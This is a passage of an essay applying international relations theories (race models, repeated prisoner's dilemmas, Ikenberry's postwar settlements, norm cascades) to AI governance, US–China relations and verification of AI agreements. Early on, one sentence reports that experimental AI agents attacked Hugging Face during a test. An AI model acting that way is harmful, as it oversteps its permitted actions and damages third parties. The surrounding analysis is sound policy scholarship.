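Knowledge of capabilities raises the danger because it shows teams when cutting corners on safety would help them win. A team that knows it is nearly level with a rival can see that a small cut in safety may decide the race, whereas a team that knows nothing about capabilities has to judge how much the cut would help against an average rival. But if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can lower the risk, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that cut corners. Halving the enmity between teams also lowers the risk, from 60 to 20 per cent for five teams that know nothing about capabilities.

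Some of the race model's assumptions fit AI development at the end of 2026 better than others. Several developers are competing, testing takes time, and each developer can try out its rivals' released AI models, which puts them nearer to the bottom row of the table than the top. But the race model assumes that one developer wins for good, and so far developers have repeatedly overtaken one another. It also assumes that only the winner can do harm, yet OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face during a test although no one had won the race. In this respect the model may understate the danger.

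In other respects the model probably overstates the danger. Its teams choose once, with no customers, courts or regulators, whereas a real developer can lose business or face a lawsuit over an unsafe AI system. Armstrong and colleagues also note that teams could agree to move away from the equilibrium. Nobody has measured μ or *e* for AI, so the percentages illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. The model also doesn't imply that developers should keep their safety practices secret, because the dangerous knowledge in it is about capability. A company could let outsiders check its precautions while revealing little about how far ahead it is.

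### The United States and China

Realism fits relations between these two governments better than relations between American companies, which are subject to legislatures and courts. Leicht argues that no major AI power has an incentive to propose terms the others could accept. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it wants, so it needs little from other countries on AI safety. Checking an agreement would require giving outsiders access to model weights (the numbers produced by training that make a model work) and training methods, which both governments increasingly treat as strategic secrets.

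Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, reach much the same conclusion. They think China cannot accept inspection of this kind, the United States has no reason to bind its industry by treaty, and enforceable agreements are therefore politically untenable for both "at present". The claim about the United States rests on a public record of resistance to regulation, but the one about China is harder to check from outside. Leicht says he is no expert on China and leaves its internal incentives aside.

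The two governments' November 2026 announcement is close to what a realist would expect. They can exchange best practices for testing without letting anyone inspect a laboratory, and "joint guardrails" with no published content commit neither side to anything. A realist would expect more only if interests changed. Leicht's example is the Washington Naval Treaty, which became possible once Britain could no longer afford the naval race and the United States had little need for more ships. The cheating on that treaty showed that governments can share an interest in signing an agreement without having an interest in complying with it.

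### Restraint that outlasts the power behind it

Realists have most difficulty explaining why states keep to restraints that disadvantage them after the power or interest that supported those restraints has gone. The START treaty is one possible case. It cut American and Soviet strategic warheads by about 40 per cent, and Downs and colleagues admit that it looks like a deep agreement with no provision for enforcement. They reply that the Soviet political system then disappeared, so the cuts may have required much less restraint than a comparison with the Cold War suggests. That is reasonable, since giving up weapons is easier once the rivalry is over. The argument is harder to apply to the non-use of nuclear weapons, which has held even in wars against opponents that could not retaliate with them.

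A realist can always suggest a hidden interest to explain restraint, such as keeping allies or avoiding a precedent, and may be right in a given case. But if the only evidence for the interest is the restraint, no surviving norm could count against the theory. To test the theory fairly, a realist would have to say in advance which interest supports a norm, and then see whether the norm fails when that interest disappears.

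Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have produced more international cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined, which complicates even this test. If ideas can change what a government wants, a norm may outlast the interest that created it by giving people a new interest.

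## The view that reciprocity can sustain norms without a central enforcer

Theorists of reciprocity accept the realist view that states are self-interested and have no authority above them, but argue that states can still keep their promises if they expect to go on dealing with one another. A state that cheats now may lose its partners' cooperation later, and if that loss outweighs the gain from cheating, it has a selfish reason to comply. Keohane, in *After Hegemony* (1984), deliberately adopts the realists' assumption that states are rational egoists and tries to show that the realists' pessimism about cooperation does not follow from it.

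### Why regimes are easier to keep than to build

Keohane compares world politics to the economist George Akerlof's example of the market for used cars. Sellers know which cars are defective and buyers don't, so buyers offer less for every car, and the owners of good ones may refuse to sell. Some sales that would have suited both sides never happen. Similarly, two governments may want the same agreement but fail to make it because neither can tell whether the other would keep it. A developer that tests its models thoroughly is like the owner of a good car if its rivals can't tell its tests from a careless company's.

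A regime reduces this uncertainty. It gives governments standards for judging one another's record, and it may include an organisation that supplies every member with the same information. It also makes agreement easier, since the parties already have a forum and some basic rules when a new question arises. Because it groups related issues, a government can give way on one in return for a concession on another.

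Links between issues also give governments a reason to comply. Keohane imagines a government whose makers of nuts and bolts want protection from imports. If it considered nuts and bolts alone, it would break the trade rules and impose a quota. But it also wants to sell semiconductors abroad, and its trading partners may retaliate against those exports. Keohane puts more weight on reputation than on retaliation. Retaliating also hurts the country that does it, so each country would rather leave it to another. When he wrote, members of the postwar trade agreement, GATT, had used its provisions for retaliation only once, and without effect. A bad reputation harms the offender alone, which gets worse terms or no agreement at all the next time it needs a partner.

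The theory explains how a regime can outlast the power that created it. Uncertainty and bargaining costs make regimes hard to build, and it may take a dominant state or a sudden crisis to start one. Once it exists, its members have working contacts, shared information and a record of cooperation, which they would have to replace if they left. They may therefore keep a regime that none of them would design the same way today. Keohane thinks this is why cooperation on trade and money did not collapse when American dominance declined in the 1970s, even though the United States broke the Bretton Woods monetary arrangements in 1971.

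This is less encouraging for AI than it may sound, because on this account the postwar regimes lasted thanks to their unusually dense networks of rules and officials. The signatories of the Paris Call and the White House accord have hardly begun to build anything comparable. They still face the difficulty of creating a regime, and they have no existing one to help them cooperate.

A norm can still last for some time with little formal organization. In 1928 the largest oil companies agreed to limit competition among themselves. Governments failed to set up an official oil regime after the Second World War, but the companies kept treating price-cutting as unacceptable, more by practice than by formal rule. Keohane counts this as a weak regime. It collapsed in the 1960s, after American companies that had worked only at home entered the international market and oil-producing governments became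 more assertive. A few companies that could watch one another had sustained the norm for decades, but it did not survive the arrival of others that had never accepted it. Frontier AI also has a small group of leading companies and is similarly exposed to newcomers. The oil companies' norm also harmed their customers, so the fact that a norm lasts does not show that it is worth having.

### When restraint pays

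Keohane builds his argument on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both gain from cooperating but each does better by cheating. Suppose two developers decide in every round whether to test their models fully or secretly cut the tests short. Each gets R, the reward for mutual restraint, if both test, and a lower payoff, P, if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets T, the temptation payoff, which is the highest, and its rival gets S, the lowest.

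In a single round, each developer does better by cheating, whatever its rival does, because T is greater than R and P is greater than S. Both therefore cheat and get P, although both would have got R if neither had cheated.

The result can change if the game continues. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a developer gives to the next round compared with the present one. It is low if the developer is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Suppose also that each developer tests until the other cheats, and after that cheats in every round. A developer that never cheats gets

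R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A developer that cheats now gets T once and P in every later round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Restraint holds if never cheating pays at least as well as cheating. Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ turns that condition into R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, the ratio is 2/4, or 0.5. A developer that values the next round at least half as much as this one has no reason to cheat, even though no court or regulator would punish it. S does not appear in the condition because a developer that cheats first never receives it.

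The condition shows only that restraint is possible. If each developer expects the other to cheat in every round, cheating is the best reply however much either values the future. So even egoists need a shared expectation of restraint before reciprocity can work, and a norm can supply that expectation.

Permanent retaliation is also dangerous, since one misunderstanding ends cooperation for good. In a milder strategy called tit for tat, a player begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod showed that this strategy does well in many situations if players value the future enough.

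### What verification changes

So far the cheat's rival has found out in time to respond in the next round. If cheating instead goes unseen for *k* rounds, the cheat collects T in each of them before its payoff falls to P. The same algebra then gives

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P),

so δ must be at least the *k*-th root of the ratio. With R at 3 and P at 1, these are the lowest values of δ at which restraint holds:

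| Rounds of cheating before the rival responds | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Verification shortens the delay. If T is 5, cutting the delay from four rounds to one lowers the required δ from 0.84 to 0.50, which could save an agreement between fairly impatient rivals. Verification also lets an honest developer prove its compliance before anyone retaliates by mistake.

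But faster detection does not shrink the prize for cheating. If T is 20, even immediate detection leaves the required δ at 0.89, higher than the 0.84 needed when T is 5 and cheating goes unseen for four rounds. For a perfectly patient developer, δ depends only on whether the contest will continue. If the required δ is 0.89, such a developer will cheat when it sees much more than a one-in-ten chance, each round, that the contest will end for good.

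A prize of that size also implies a heavy loss for the other side. In the standard definition of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint must yield a higher payoff than taking turns at cheating, so R must exceed the average of T and S. If T is 20 and R is 3, S must be below −14. Those payoffs fit a race in which each side regards the other's victory as a catastrophe.

Rivals may also be unable to punish an outright winner. The race model in the previous section assumes that one team wins permanently, and a developer or state in that position would no longer need its rivals' cooperation. As Keohane notes, concern for reputation restrains a party only if others can see what it does and can still retaliate effectively. Inspectors would therefore have to discover a forbidden training run early enough for someone to stop it. If they did, the cheat would never collect T, and the formula would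 understate the effect of verification.

### Punishing those who fail to punish

Retaliation in kind makes little sense for a safety norm. If one developer skips its tests and the others respond by skipping theirs, they punish the public along with the offender. It would be better to punish only the offender, for example by refusing to buy its models. But customers who refuse lose the use of those models, so each would prefer to let the others do it.

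Axelrod simulated this problem in 1986. He gave 20 computer players repeated chances to cheat. A player who cheated gained 3 points, and every other player lost 1. Any player who saw the cheating could punish it, which took 9 points from the cheater and 2 from the punisher. Players differed in boldness (how great a risk of being seen they would accept) and vengefulness (how often they punished). After every four rounds, the most successful players had two copies each in the next generation and the least successful had none. A few random mutations kept some variety in the population.

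In Axelrod's simulation, players rarely gained by punishing cheats, so vengefulness tended to die out and cheating spread. He then added a metanorm, a norm about enforcing other norms, which let players punish anyone who saw cheating and did not punish it. He ran this version five times, for 100 generations each, and the norm against cheating became established every time. He concluded that metanorms could prevent cheating if the starting conditions were favourable enough.

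In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt Axelrod's simulation on much faster computers and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations their results matched Axelrod's, but in the long run the norm usually collapsed even with the metanorm in place.

The norm failed because its success removed the incentive to punish cheats. Once almost nobody cheated, the few remaining cheats acted only when they were unlikely to be seen, and players who failed to punish them were unlikely to be seen either. Vengeful players then had no advantage over lenient ones, so vengefulness could drift down without any visible effect. When bolder players eventually appeared, too few others were willing to punish them.

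Small changes in the rules also reversed Axelrod's result. Galan and Izquierdo cut the points that both sides lose when someone punishes a non-punisher to a tenth, which they thought more realistic, and the norm collapsed quickly. People may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting, but they seldom grumble at those who failed to complain about it. Raising the gain from cheating from 3 points to 10 made the norm hold in almost every run, because the extra temptation produced enough breaches to keep the punishers active. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players are assumed to be willing to punish, so a larger temptation always makes restraint harder.

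Real norms may not decay in the same way. Nobody knows how many years a simulated generation represents, and Axelrod's definition of a norm covers only what people do and whether others punish them, not what they think is right. But the later runs remove a reason for believing that enforcement will sustain itself once people start punishing those who don't enforce. If several years passed without a testing scandal, customers and officials might stop asking developers for evidence, and nobody would notice the change until a developer took advantage of it.

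### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The nuclear powers once kept a safety-related promise for almost three years without a treaty. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year from the start of talks in Geneva on 31 October, provided the Soviet Union did not test either. Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November and then stopped as well.

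The negotiators in Geneva never agreed on a treaty. Underground explosions were hard to distinguish from earthquakes, and the two sides could not settle how many inspections each would have to accept. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that his country would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no such promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960, but the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union still did not resume testing.

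This is good evidence for reciprocity. Each side tied its own restraint to the other's, and each could detect large explosions in the atmosphere from outside the other's territory. But the promise was easy to keep at first, because all three countries had just completed heavy programmes of tests and had results to study. It probably became harder to keep as their weapons designers came up with new ideas they could not test.

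On 30 August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It exploded a bomb on 1 September and dozens more over about two months, including the largest ever, at roughly 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground testing on 15 September.

This failure occurred because the value of testing had changed compared with continued restraint. In the terms of the repeated game, T had risen, or Soviet leaders had come to care less about keeping the arrangement going. Slow detection was not the cause, since the Soviet Union announced its plans and no inspector can prevent a party from leaving an agreement openly.

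Better verification might have given the other side more warning. A test series on that scale must have taken months to prepare, and outsiders could detect an explosion but not the preparations. The United States did not resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962, so the country that left first gained a head start. An agreement to pause AI training would have the same weakness if it covered only training. A developer could collect chips and data while observing the pause, then withdraw and start training at once. The test ban treaty of 1963 left out underground tests, which the parties had found hardest to check from a distance.

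### How far anyone could check an AI agreement

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements begin with chips, because chips are easier to count than ideas. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that frontier training needs enormous data centres, and that many steps in making the hardware depend on only one to three companies, whereas each nuclear good under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He proposes an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and a ban on importing the most advanced chips for countries without approved regulation of frontier AI. Other countries could then punish a cheat without lowering their own safety standards, as retaliation in kind would require. This would work only while large training runs needed scarce chips, and Belfield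 accepts that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken his case.

One method he describes would let an auditor check whether a data centre's chips are in use without learning what work they are doing. The auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to chips chosen at random. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run.

A more ambitious plan would attach to each AI chip a second processor that could prove how the chip had been used. In *Part III* of a study of such devices, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider how rival countries could come to trust them. Inspectors would watch the factories and test a random sample of their output. If a manufacturer slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production and inspectors tested one device in every 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of catching at least one.

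In the repeated game, if T is 5, restraint requires a δ of 0.50 when cheating is certain to be discovered, and only about 0.61 when each round of cheating has a 63 per cent chance of discovery. Aarne and Petrie also want several independent layers of checks, which would improve the odds of discovery. But they warn that existing security hardware would often be inadequate, because chip companies hurry their products to market and plan for less capable attackers than a hostile state. If two blocs could not agree on a design, each could supply its own processor, and the device would shut down whenever the two processors gave different results.

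Much of this technology was not ready when its proponents described it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged many of the ideal solutions technically out of reach, but thought that physical inspection of data centres could often replace them. Inspection avoids the engineering problem but raises a political one, because Washington and Beijing are reluctant to let each other's inspectors in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out up to six overlapping layers of verification, so that an agreement does not depend on any one method. The technical layers still needed research, pilot projects and attempts by friendly experts to defeat them. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, August 2026) described the engineers working on such technology as a small group.

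Protection for whistleblowers would need the least preparation, but it would probably work much better in some countries than in others. Keohane argues that a government that leaks has an advantage in making agreements, because foreigners can see whether it means what it says. American officials might worry that a whistleblower scheme would expose cheating in California but miss it in China, and could decide not to rely on it for that reason.

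Inspectors would also need to know what to look for. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals to regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. The proposed thresholds run from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference, and any threshold would need regular revision as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing. Two governments could still agree on a threshold and count the operations used. They could not measure safety itself this way because, as Britain's AI Security Institute has acknowledged, present tests cannot certify that a system is safe. Each side could in good faith accuse the other of cheating, and reciprocity works badly when the parties disagree about who cheated first.

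Outsiders could learn more by working inside a developer. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed giving independent evaluators the same access as employees while a model is in training. In *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* (The Indian Express, 2026), the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but no outside evaluator has a continuing right to be in the laboratory. Under either arrangement, a government could learn what its own companies were doing, but a rival government could not unless the evaluators were allowed to report abroad.

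The understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI would be even harder to verify. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. Another country may be unable to tell whether an officer studied an AI system's recommendation for an hour or approved it without reading it.

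## The view that lasting norms need a negotiated settlement

Reciprocity works best between parties that can punish each other. A weak state can do little to punish a much stronger one, so it needs some other reason to believe the strong state will keep its word. The Princeton political scientist G. John Ikenberry (2000) argues in *After Victory* that a negotiated bargain can provide that reason, drawing on the settlements that followed great wars.

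### How a winner turns power into order

A great war destroys the old rules and leaves one state far stronger than the rest. Ikenberry calls this a "windfall" of power, and he thinks the winner has three choices. It can dominate, using its strength to prevail in every dispute over who gets what. It can abandon the others and go home. Or it can institutionalise its position by building rules and organisations that other states are willing to accept.

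Weaker states fear that if they tie themselves to the winner, it may dominate them, or abandon them once they depend on its protection. They could instead refuse to commit, wait for the winner to decline and then ask for better terms. To get their agreement now, the winner has to make both domination and abandonment less likely.

The winner limits itself by agreeing to work through institutions in which the others have a say, and it commits to staying in them. In return, the others accept an order that suits the winner. The winner gives up some immediate gains for an advantage that should last longer. Ikenberry doesn't think this requires generosity. After 1945 the United States tried to bind other states while leaving itself as free as possible, but the institutions inevitably limited American power too.

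On this account, such an order lasts because losing a dispute no longer means risking everything. Ikenberry compares it to a constitution. A party that wins an election gets to govern, but it can't use one victory to shut its opponents out for good, so they can accept defeat and try again. He says institutions limit the "returns to power". Governments also build more and more links around the institutions, which makes the institutions harder to replace.

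Keohane is mainly interested in how institutions discourage cheating once a hegemon has declined. Ikenberry thinks institutions matter from the beginning, because they make the hegemon's power acceptable. He claims that ties among the industrial democracies have become so deep that the cheating Keohane worries about is either impossible or unimportant.

### Three settlements compared

Ikenberry expects such a bargain to be easier to reach when the power gap is large and the parties are democracies. A large gap gives the winner more to offer and the weaker states more reason to want protection from the winner. Democracies can make more credible promises, partly because foreigners can see how they reach decisions and try to influence those decisions. He uses these two variables to compare the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945.

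| | 1815 | 1919 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state | Britain | United States | United States |
| Size of its lead | Smaller than America's in 1945 | Smaller than in 1945 | Largest of the three |
| Other main parties | Mostly not democracies | Mostly democracies among the Western powers | Industrial democracies |
| Result | Closer ties between the great powers, but no general security guarantee | Ambitious plans, but no lasting bargain | A dense set of institutions that outlived the Cold War |

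In 1815 the powers discussed a general guarantee of one another's security. Ikenberry says it failed mainly because the governments could not make binding commitments. The foreign policy of Tsar Alexander I of Russia, for example, was highly personal and eccentric, so his promises were a poor guide to what Russia would do later.

President Woodrow Wilson had better conditions in 1919, and Ikenberry thinks a bargain was within reach. He blames its failure on Wilson's stubborn ideas about law and institutions, clumsy use of American power and missed opportunities, and on conflicts of interest among the allies. Between 1944 and 1951, by contrast, the United States led the creation of the United Nations, the Bretton Woods institutions for money and finance, NATO and a security treaty with Japan.

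These cases give the theory only one clear success. If Wilson's personality could prevent a bargain that the conditions favoured, the two variables show when a settlement is possible but not whether anyone will reach it. The democracies' fear of the Soviet Union could also explain the success of 1945. Ikenberry accepts that this makes the Cold War years hard to interpret, so he relies more on the 1990s. The Soviet threat had gone by then, yet NATO survived, and Germany and Japan did not return to military rivalry with the United States.

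The historian J. M. Roberts was not persuaded by the comparison. In *Pushing Restraint* (2001), his review of the book, he points out that the United States demobilised so quickly after the First World War that it lost its military power almost overnight, and that in 1945 it had no answer to the Red Army's control of Eastern Europe. A "leading state" may therefore lead much less than the label implies. Roberts also asks why the book leaves out the congresses of Paris in 1856 and Berlin in 1878, which helped the great powers manage the decline of the Ottoman Empire for about half a century without a major war.

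His most damaging objection is that voters in a democracy can choose a leader who rejects what the last one promised, even though elections also let foreigners see where the country is heading. Statesmen in nineteenth-century Europe often complained that a parliamentary government in England could not commit its successors to an agreement.

### When the leader turns against its own order

American policy after 2000 gave this objection more force. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 even though France and Germany, two of its main allies, opposed the war. Deudney and Ikenberry (2017) attribute the war to the pursuit of American primacy, so on Ikenberry's own reading the institutions did not restrain the leading state when it badly wanted to act. But the alliances survived the quarrel, as his theory would predict. Critics doubt there was ever as much restraint as he describes. The Cato Institute,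 a libertarian think tank, published a paper arguing that the postwar order was at times "neither very liberal nor very orderly".

In *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), Ikenberry considered how the book stood up to the Iraq War, the rise of China, the debate over whether America had an empire, and what he called the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order. The last of these is the hardest for the theory to explain. During Trump's first term, Ikenberry wrote that orders built by great powers "have usually ended in murder, not suicide". The theory explains why a leading state would accept limits to keep a favourable system, but not why it would start dismantling that system while it was still the strongest member. A realist would say that American leaders had stopped believing that the order served their interests.

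By February 2026, Ikenberry had come to think the liberal international order was more likely to collapse, though he still thought its institutions were "very hard to kill" (*John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, Maben, 2026). A president can weaken NATO but needs an act of Congress to leave it. Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the countries of Western Europe have their own reasons to keep these institutions going until the United States returns.

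This is only a partial defence, since an alliance can exist on paper for years without affecting what its members do. Ikenberry also told Maben that other governments now know a president like Trump can return, and that polarised societies find it harder to make international commitments. He wants Congress to reduce what presidents can do by executive order. These remarks in effect revise his second variable, since it is not enough for the leading state to be a democracy if its main parties disagree about whether to keep the bargain. The United States would be the strongest party to any AI settlement, so other governments would have to ask whether it would keep its promises after the next election.

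### Why a deal that lasts is hard to reach

Ikenberry notes that weaker states might prefer to wait for a better deal, and Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, shows why waiting can be rational even when every party wants an agreement. Earlier theorists tended to sort international problems into two types. In a coordination problem, such as choosing a telecommunications standard, the parties need to settle on the same option. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party is tempted to cheat. Fearon argues that almost every attempt at cooperation involves both problems, because governments must first choose among many possible agreements and then enforce the one they choose.

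Parties negotiating a deal would all prefer any of several options to no deal, but they disagree about which is best. They make offers or hold out, and both sides can bluff because neither knows the least that the other would accept. Fearon's model combines this bargaining with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the parties enforce whatever they agreed.

Across the two phases, expecting a long relationship can both help and hinder cooperation. It makes cheating less attractive, as theorists of reciprocity say, but it also gives each party more reason to hold out for good terms, because the parties will have to live with them for longer.

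Some arithmetic, much simpler than Fearon's model, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two sides have two possible agreements. Each agreement is worth 4 points a round to the side it favours and 2 to the other, while having no agreement is worth nothing. A side that gives way now gets 2 points in every round. If it holds out for one more round, it gets nothing in that round. From then on it gets 4 points a round if its rival has given way, which happens with probability *p*, and otherwise it gives way itself and gets 2. As before, δ is the weight that a side gives to the next round. Holding out pays if

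δ(2 + 2*p*)/(1 − δ) ≥ 2/(1 − δ), which simplifies to *p* ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

When δ is 0.5, a side has reason to hold out only if it is certain that its rival will give way. An 11 per cent chance is enough when δ is 0.9, and a 1 per cent chance when δ is 0.99. Because both sides make the same calculation, two patient rivals who could easily enforce an agreement may go without one for a long time. Fearon suggests that this explains the arms competition of the early Cold War better than a theory that considers only enforcement.

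It also creates a difficulty for Ikenberry, because the more firmly a settlement locks in its terms, the harder the parties will fight over them beforehand. His idea of limited losses could ease the problem, since a party that can reopen a bad clause in five years has less reason to hold out today. But the leading state would then have a less secure advantage, and may not think that advantage is worth the limits on its own power.

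High stakes in AI could delay a settlement or hasten it, depending on what the parties think is at stake. If they believe that AI will decide who is richest and strongest for decades, they have more reason to hold out for better terms. When the better agreement is worth 10 points instead of 4, the worse one is still worth 2 and δ is 0.9, holding out is worthwhile even with a 3 per cent chance that the rival will give way. Delay is more harmful to the parties if they believe that AI endangers everyone. With agreements worth 4 and 2 and the same δ, but a loss of 6 points to each side from accidents in every round without a deal, holding out is worthwhile only if the rival has at least a 44 per cent chance of giving way.

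A freeze that held every developer at its present level would preserve the American lead over China, while a common ceiling on training would let Chinese developers catch up. Washington and Beijing might both prefer either arrangement to an unrestricted race and still argue for years over which to choose. Each can also exaggerate how well it would do without a deal, because neither can see how close the other's laboratories are to an important advance.

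A belief that the race will end soon doesn't help much. It lowers δ, the weight the parties give to future payoffs, which makes them less willing to hold out for better terms but more willing to cheat, so they might reach a deal quickly and then break it.

### Managing without one settlement

If a comprehensive bargain is this hard to reach, the parties may do better with several smaller ones. Keohane and Victor (2010) make this case in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, written after governments had spent two decades trying to build a single system for climate change. They describe a range from a single institution with comprehensive rules to several institutions with few or no connections. A regime complex lies between the two, with some links between its parts.

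They expect a single regime only if nearly all the most powerful actors want similar things across the whole issue. The postwar trade agreement came close to meeting this condition, because each member gained a great deal from access to the others' markets and the rules extended those gains to all members. Climate change involves a wider range of problems, and governments differ more in what they want and what they can deliver.

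Almost every state belongs to the UN climate convention, but its Kyoto Protocol imposed no obligations on developing countries, and the United States never ratified it. Governments therefore also worked through other bodies. The Bush administration brought together sixteen states in 2007 to discuss a more flexible approach to emissions. The G20 agreed in 2009 to reduce fossil fuel subsidies, and the World Bank set up funds for clean technology and forests. Some studies found that the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer had done more than Kyoto to limit warming gases.

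Keohane and Victor see two main advantages in this untidiness. Governments can act on the parts of a problem where they agree, and they can change one arrangement as knowledge improves without reopening the others. Fearon's argument suggests another advantage. Less depends on the terms of a small agreement, so the parties have less reason to hold out for better ones.

A government can also exploit the lack of hierarchy among bodies by taking each dispute to the one most likely to favour it. Keohane and Victor would judge a loose arrangement by its coherence, effectiveness and accountability, and by whether its rules are clear, whether it can last and whether it rests on sound knowledge. They do not assume that such an arrangement is good.

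Their prediction that no comprehensive regime would emerge has held up fairly well. The Paris Agreement of 2015 has nearly universal membership but lets each country set its own target. Their hope that a regime complex would be effective has held up less well. The arrangements have lasted, but global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were higher in the mid-2020s than when they made the prediction.

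For AI, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, recommends a similar division of work. Separate institutions would build a shared scientific understanding of AI, set standards, spread AI's benefits to poorer countries and prevent uses that threaten international security. In 2023 three of OpenAI's founders had proposed a single body for superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but interest in a single institution faded within a year. With separate institutions, membership can vary with the task, so a scientific panel might include every country while a security arrangement might need only a few. Governments can also begin with declarations and leave treaties until later.

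The paper admits that such a system can leave gaps and duplicate work. Rivals can also set up competing bodies, as the United States and China have tended to do, and the paper cites the governance of cyberspace as a warning of how far this can go. The agreements of late 2026 already had some of this problem, since a company could choose the less demanding one. Google and Meta signed the White House accord but not the Paris Call.

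Partial coverage may also be worth less for AI than for climate change. Emissions add up, so an agreement that covers half of them can do roughly half the good of one that covers them all. But if one reckless developer could cause a catastrophe, rules that bind all the others leave much of the danger in place. A regime complex is better suited to harms that grow with the number of careless users and companies, such as fraud, than to a single catastrophic accident.

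### What an AI settlement would have to trade

No government or company has proposed a full settlement for AI. Ikenberry's theory suggests that such a settlement would require each party to give up something the others value, in return for some protection from being dominated or abandoned.

| Party | What it could give up or offer | What it would probably want |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | Freedom to train and release models without outside approval | The same limits on rivals, consistent rules and protection of trade secrets |
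| United States | Some of its lead, and its freedom to cut other countries off from chips and models | Proof that Chinese developers are under similar limits |
| China | Secrecy about its large data centres, and some freedom to catch up | More access to advanced chips, and assurance that safety rules will not keep it behind |
| States without frontier models | Markets, sites for data centres and help in controlling the supply of chips | Reliable access to models, warning of dangers and a say in the rules |

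A bargain between the United States and its allies comes closest to the conditions of 1945. The allies are mostly democracies, are far behind in AI, and have reason to fear both American control of the technology and a sudden loss of access to it. Some have something valuable to offer. A Dutch company makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan produce most of those chips. A poor country with neither a large market nor a place in the supply chain has much less to bargain with, so the United States would have little reason to accept limits to win its consent.

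Developers would not all want the same terms either. A leading company might accept outside audits that a rival could find expensive, but resist a limit on training that would let the rival catch up. Governments could impose a common rule on companies in their own countries, but an American company would still ask whether its Chinese competitors were subject to the same rule.

The conditions for a settlement that includes China are much worse. The power gap is smaller, China is not a democracy, and the United States has become a less reliable partner. An agreement among democracies could avoid these problems, but American companies would have to accept limits that some of their strongest competitors would not face.

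Any agreement with China would probably involve exchanging chips for inspections of Chinese data centres. Neither side would want to go first, because the United States could not easily take back delivered chips and China could not undo what inspectors had learned. They could proceed in instalments, with a limited shipment of chips after each round of inspections, so that neither would lose much if the other stopped.

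## The view that norms rest on shared expectations and can survive dispute

Constructivists doubt that parties must strike a bargain of this kind before a norm can form. They argue that governments and companies act partly on their sense of what a respectable government or company does, and that this sense can spread and last among parties that have never negotiated terms. They also think that norms can change what each party wants, which realists and theorists of reciprocity mostly take as given.

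### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, people they call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments that an accepted practice is wrong. Henry Dunant, for example, a Swiss banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found what became the Red Cross and campaigned for armies to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral. He and his colleagues had to convince commanders that captured medics were not spoils of war.

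If enough states adopt the norm, it reaches a tipping point and the second stage, a "norm cascade", begins. Governments then adopt the norm largely because others have. They want to belong and to look legitimate abroad and to their own citizens, and their leaders want people to think well of them. In the third stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and follow it almost automatically.

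Votes for women fit this pattern well. Between 1848, when American campaigners met at Seneca Falls, and 1930, 20 countries gave women the vote, about one every four years. All of them did so under strong pressure from domestic suffrage organisations. Some 48 more countries followed in the next 20 years, more than two a year, and even countries without a domestic campaign adopted the norm.

Finnemore and Sikkink think norms rarely tip before about a third of states have accepted them, though they admit nobody had explained why tipping happens or how to predict it. It also matters which states accept the norm. They call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state's support. France and Britain produced land mines, so their support for a ban in 1997 mattered more than that of a country that had none. The ban spread even though the United States refused to join.

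Women's suffrage began to spread rapidly between countries before governments had any international rules or organisation for it, so a norm can spread widely without an institutional settlement. Finnemore and Sikkink still think such rules usually help, because they define what counts as a violation and give governments a procedure for coordinating their disapproval.

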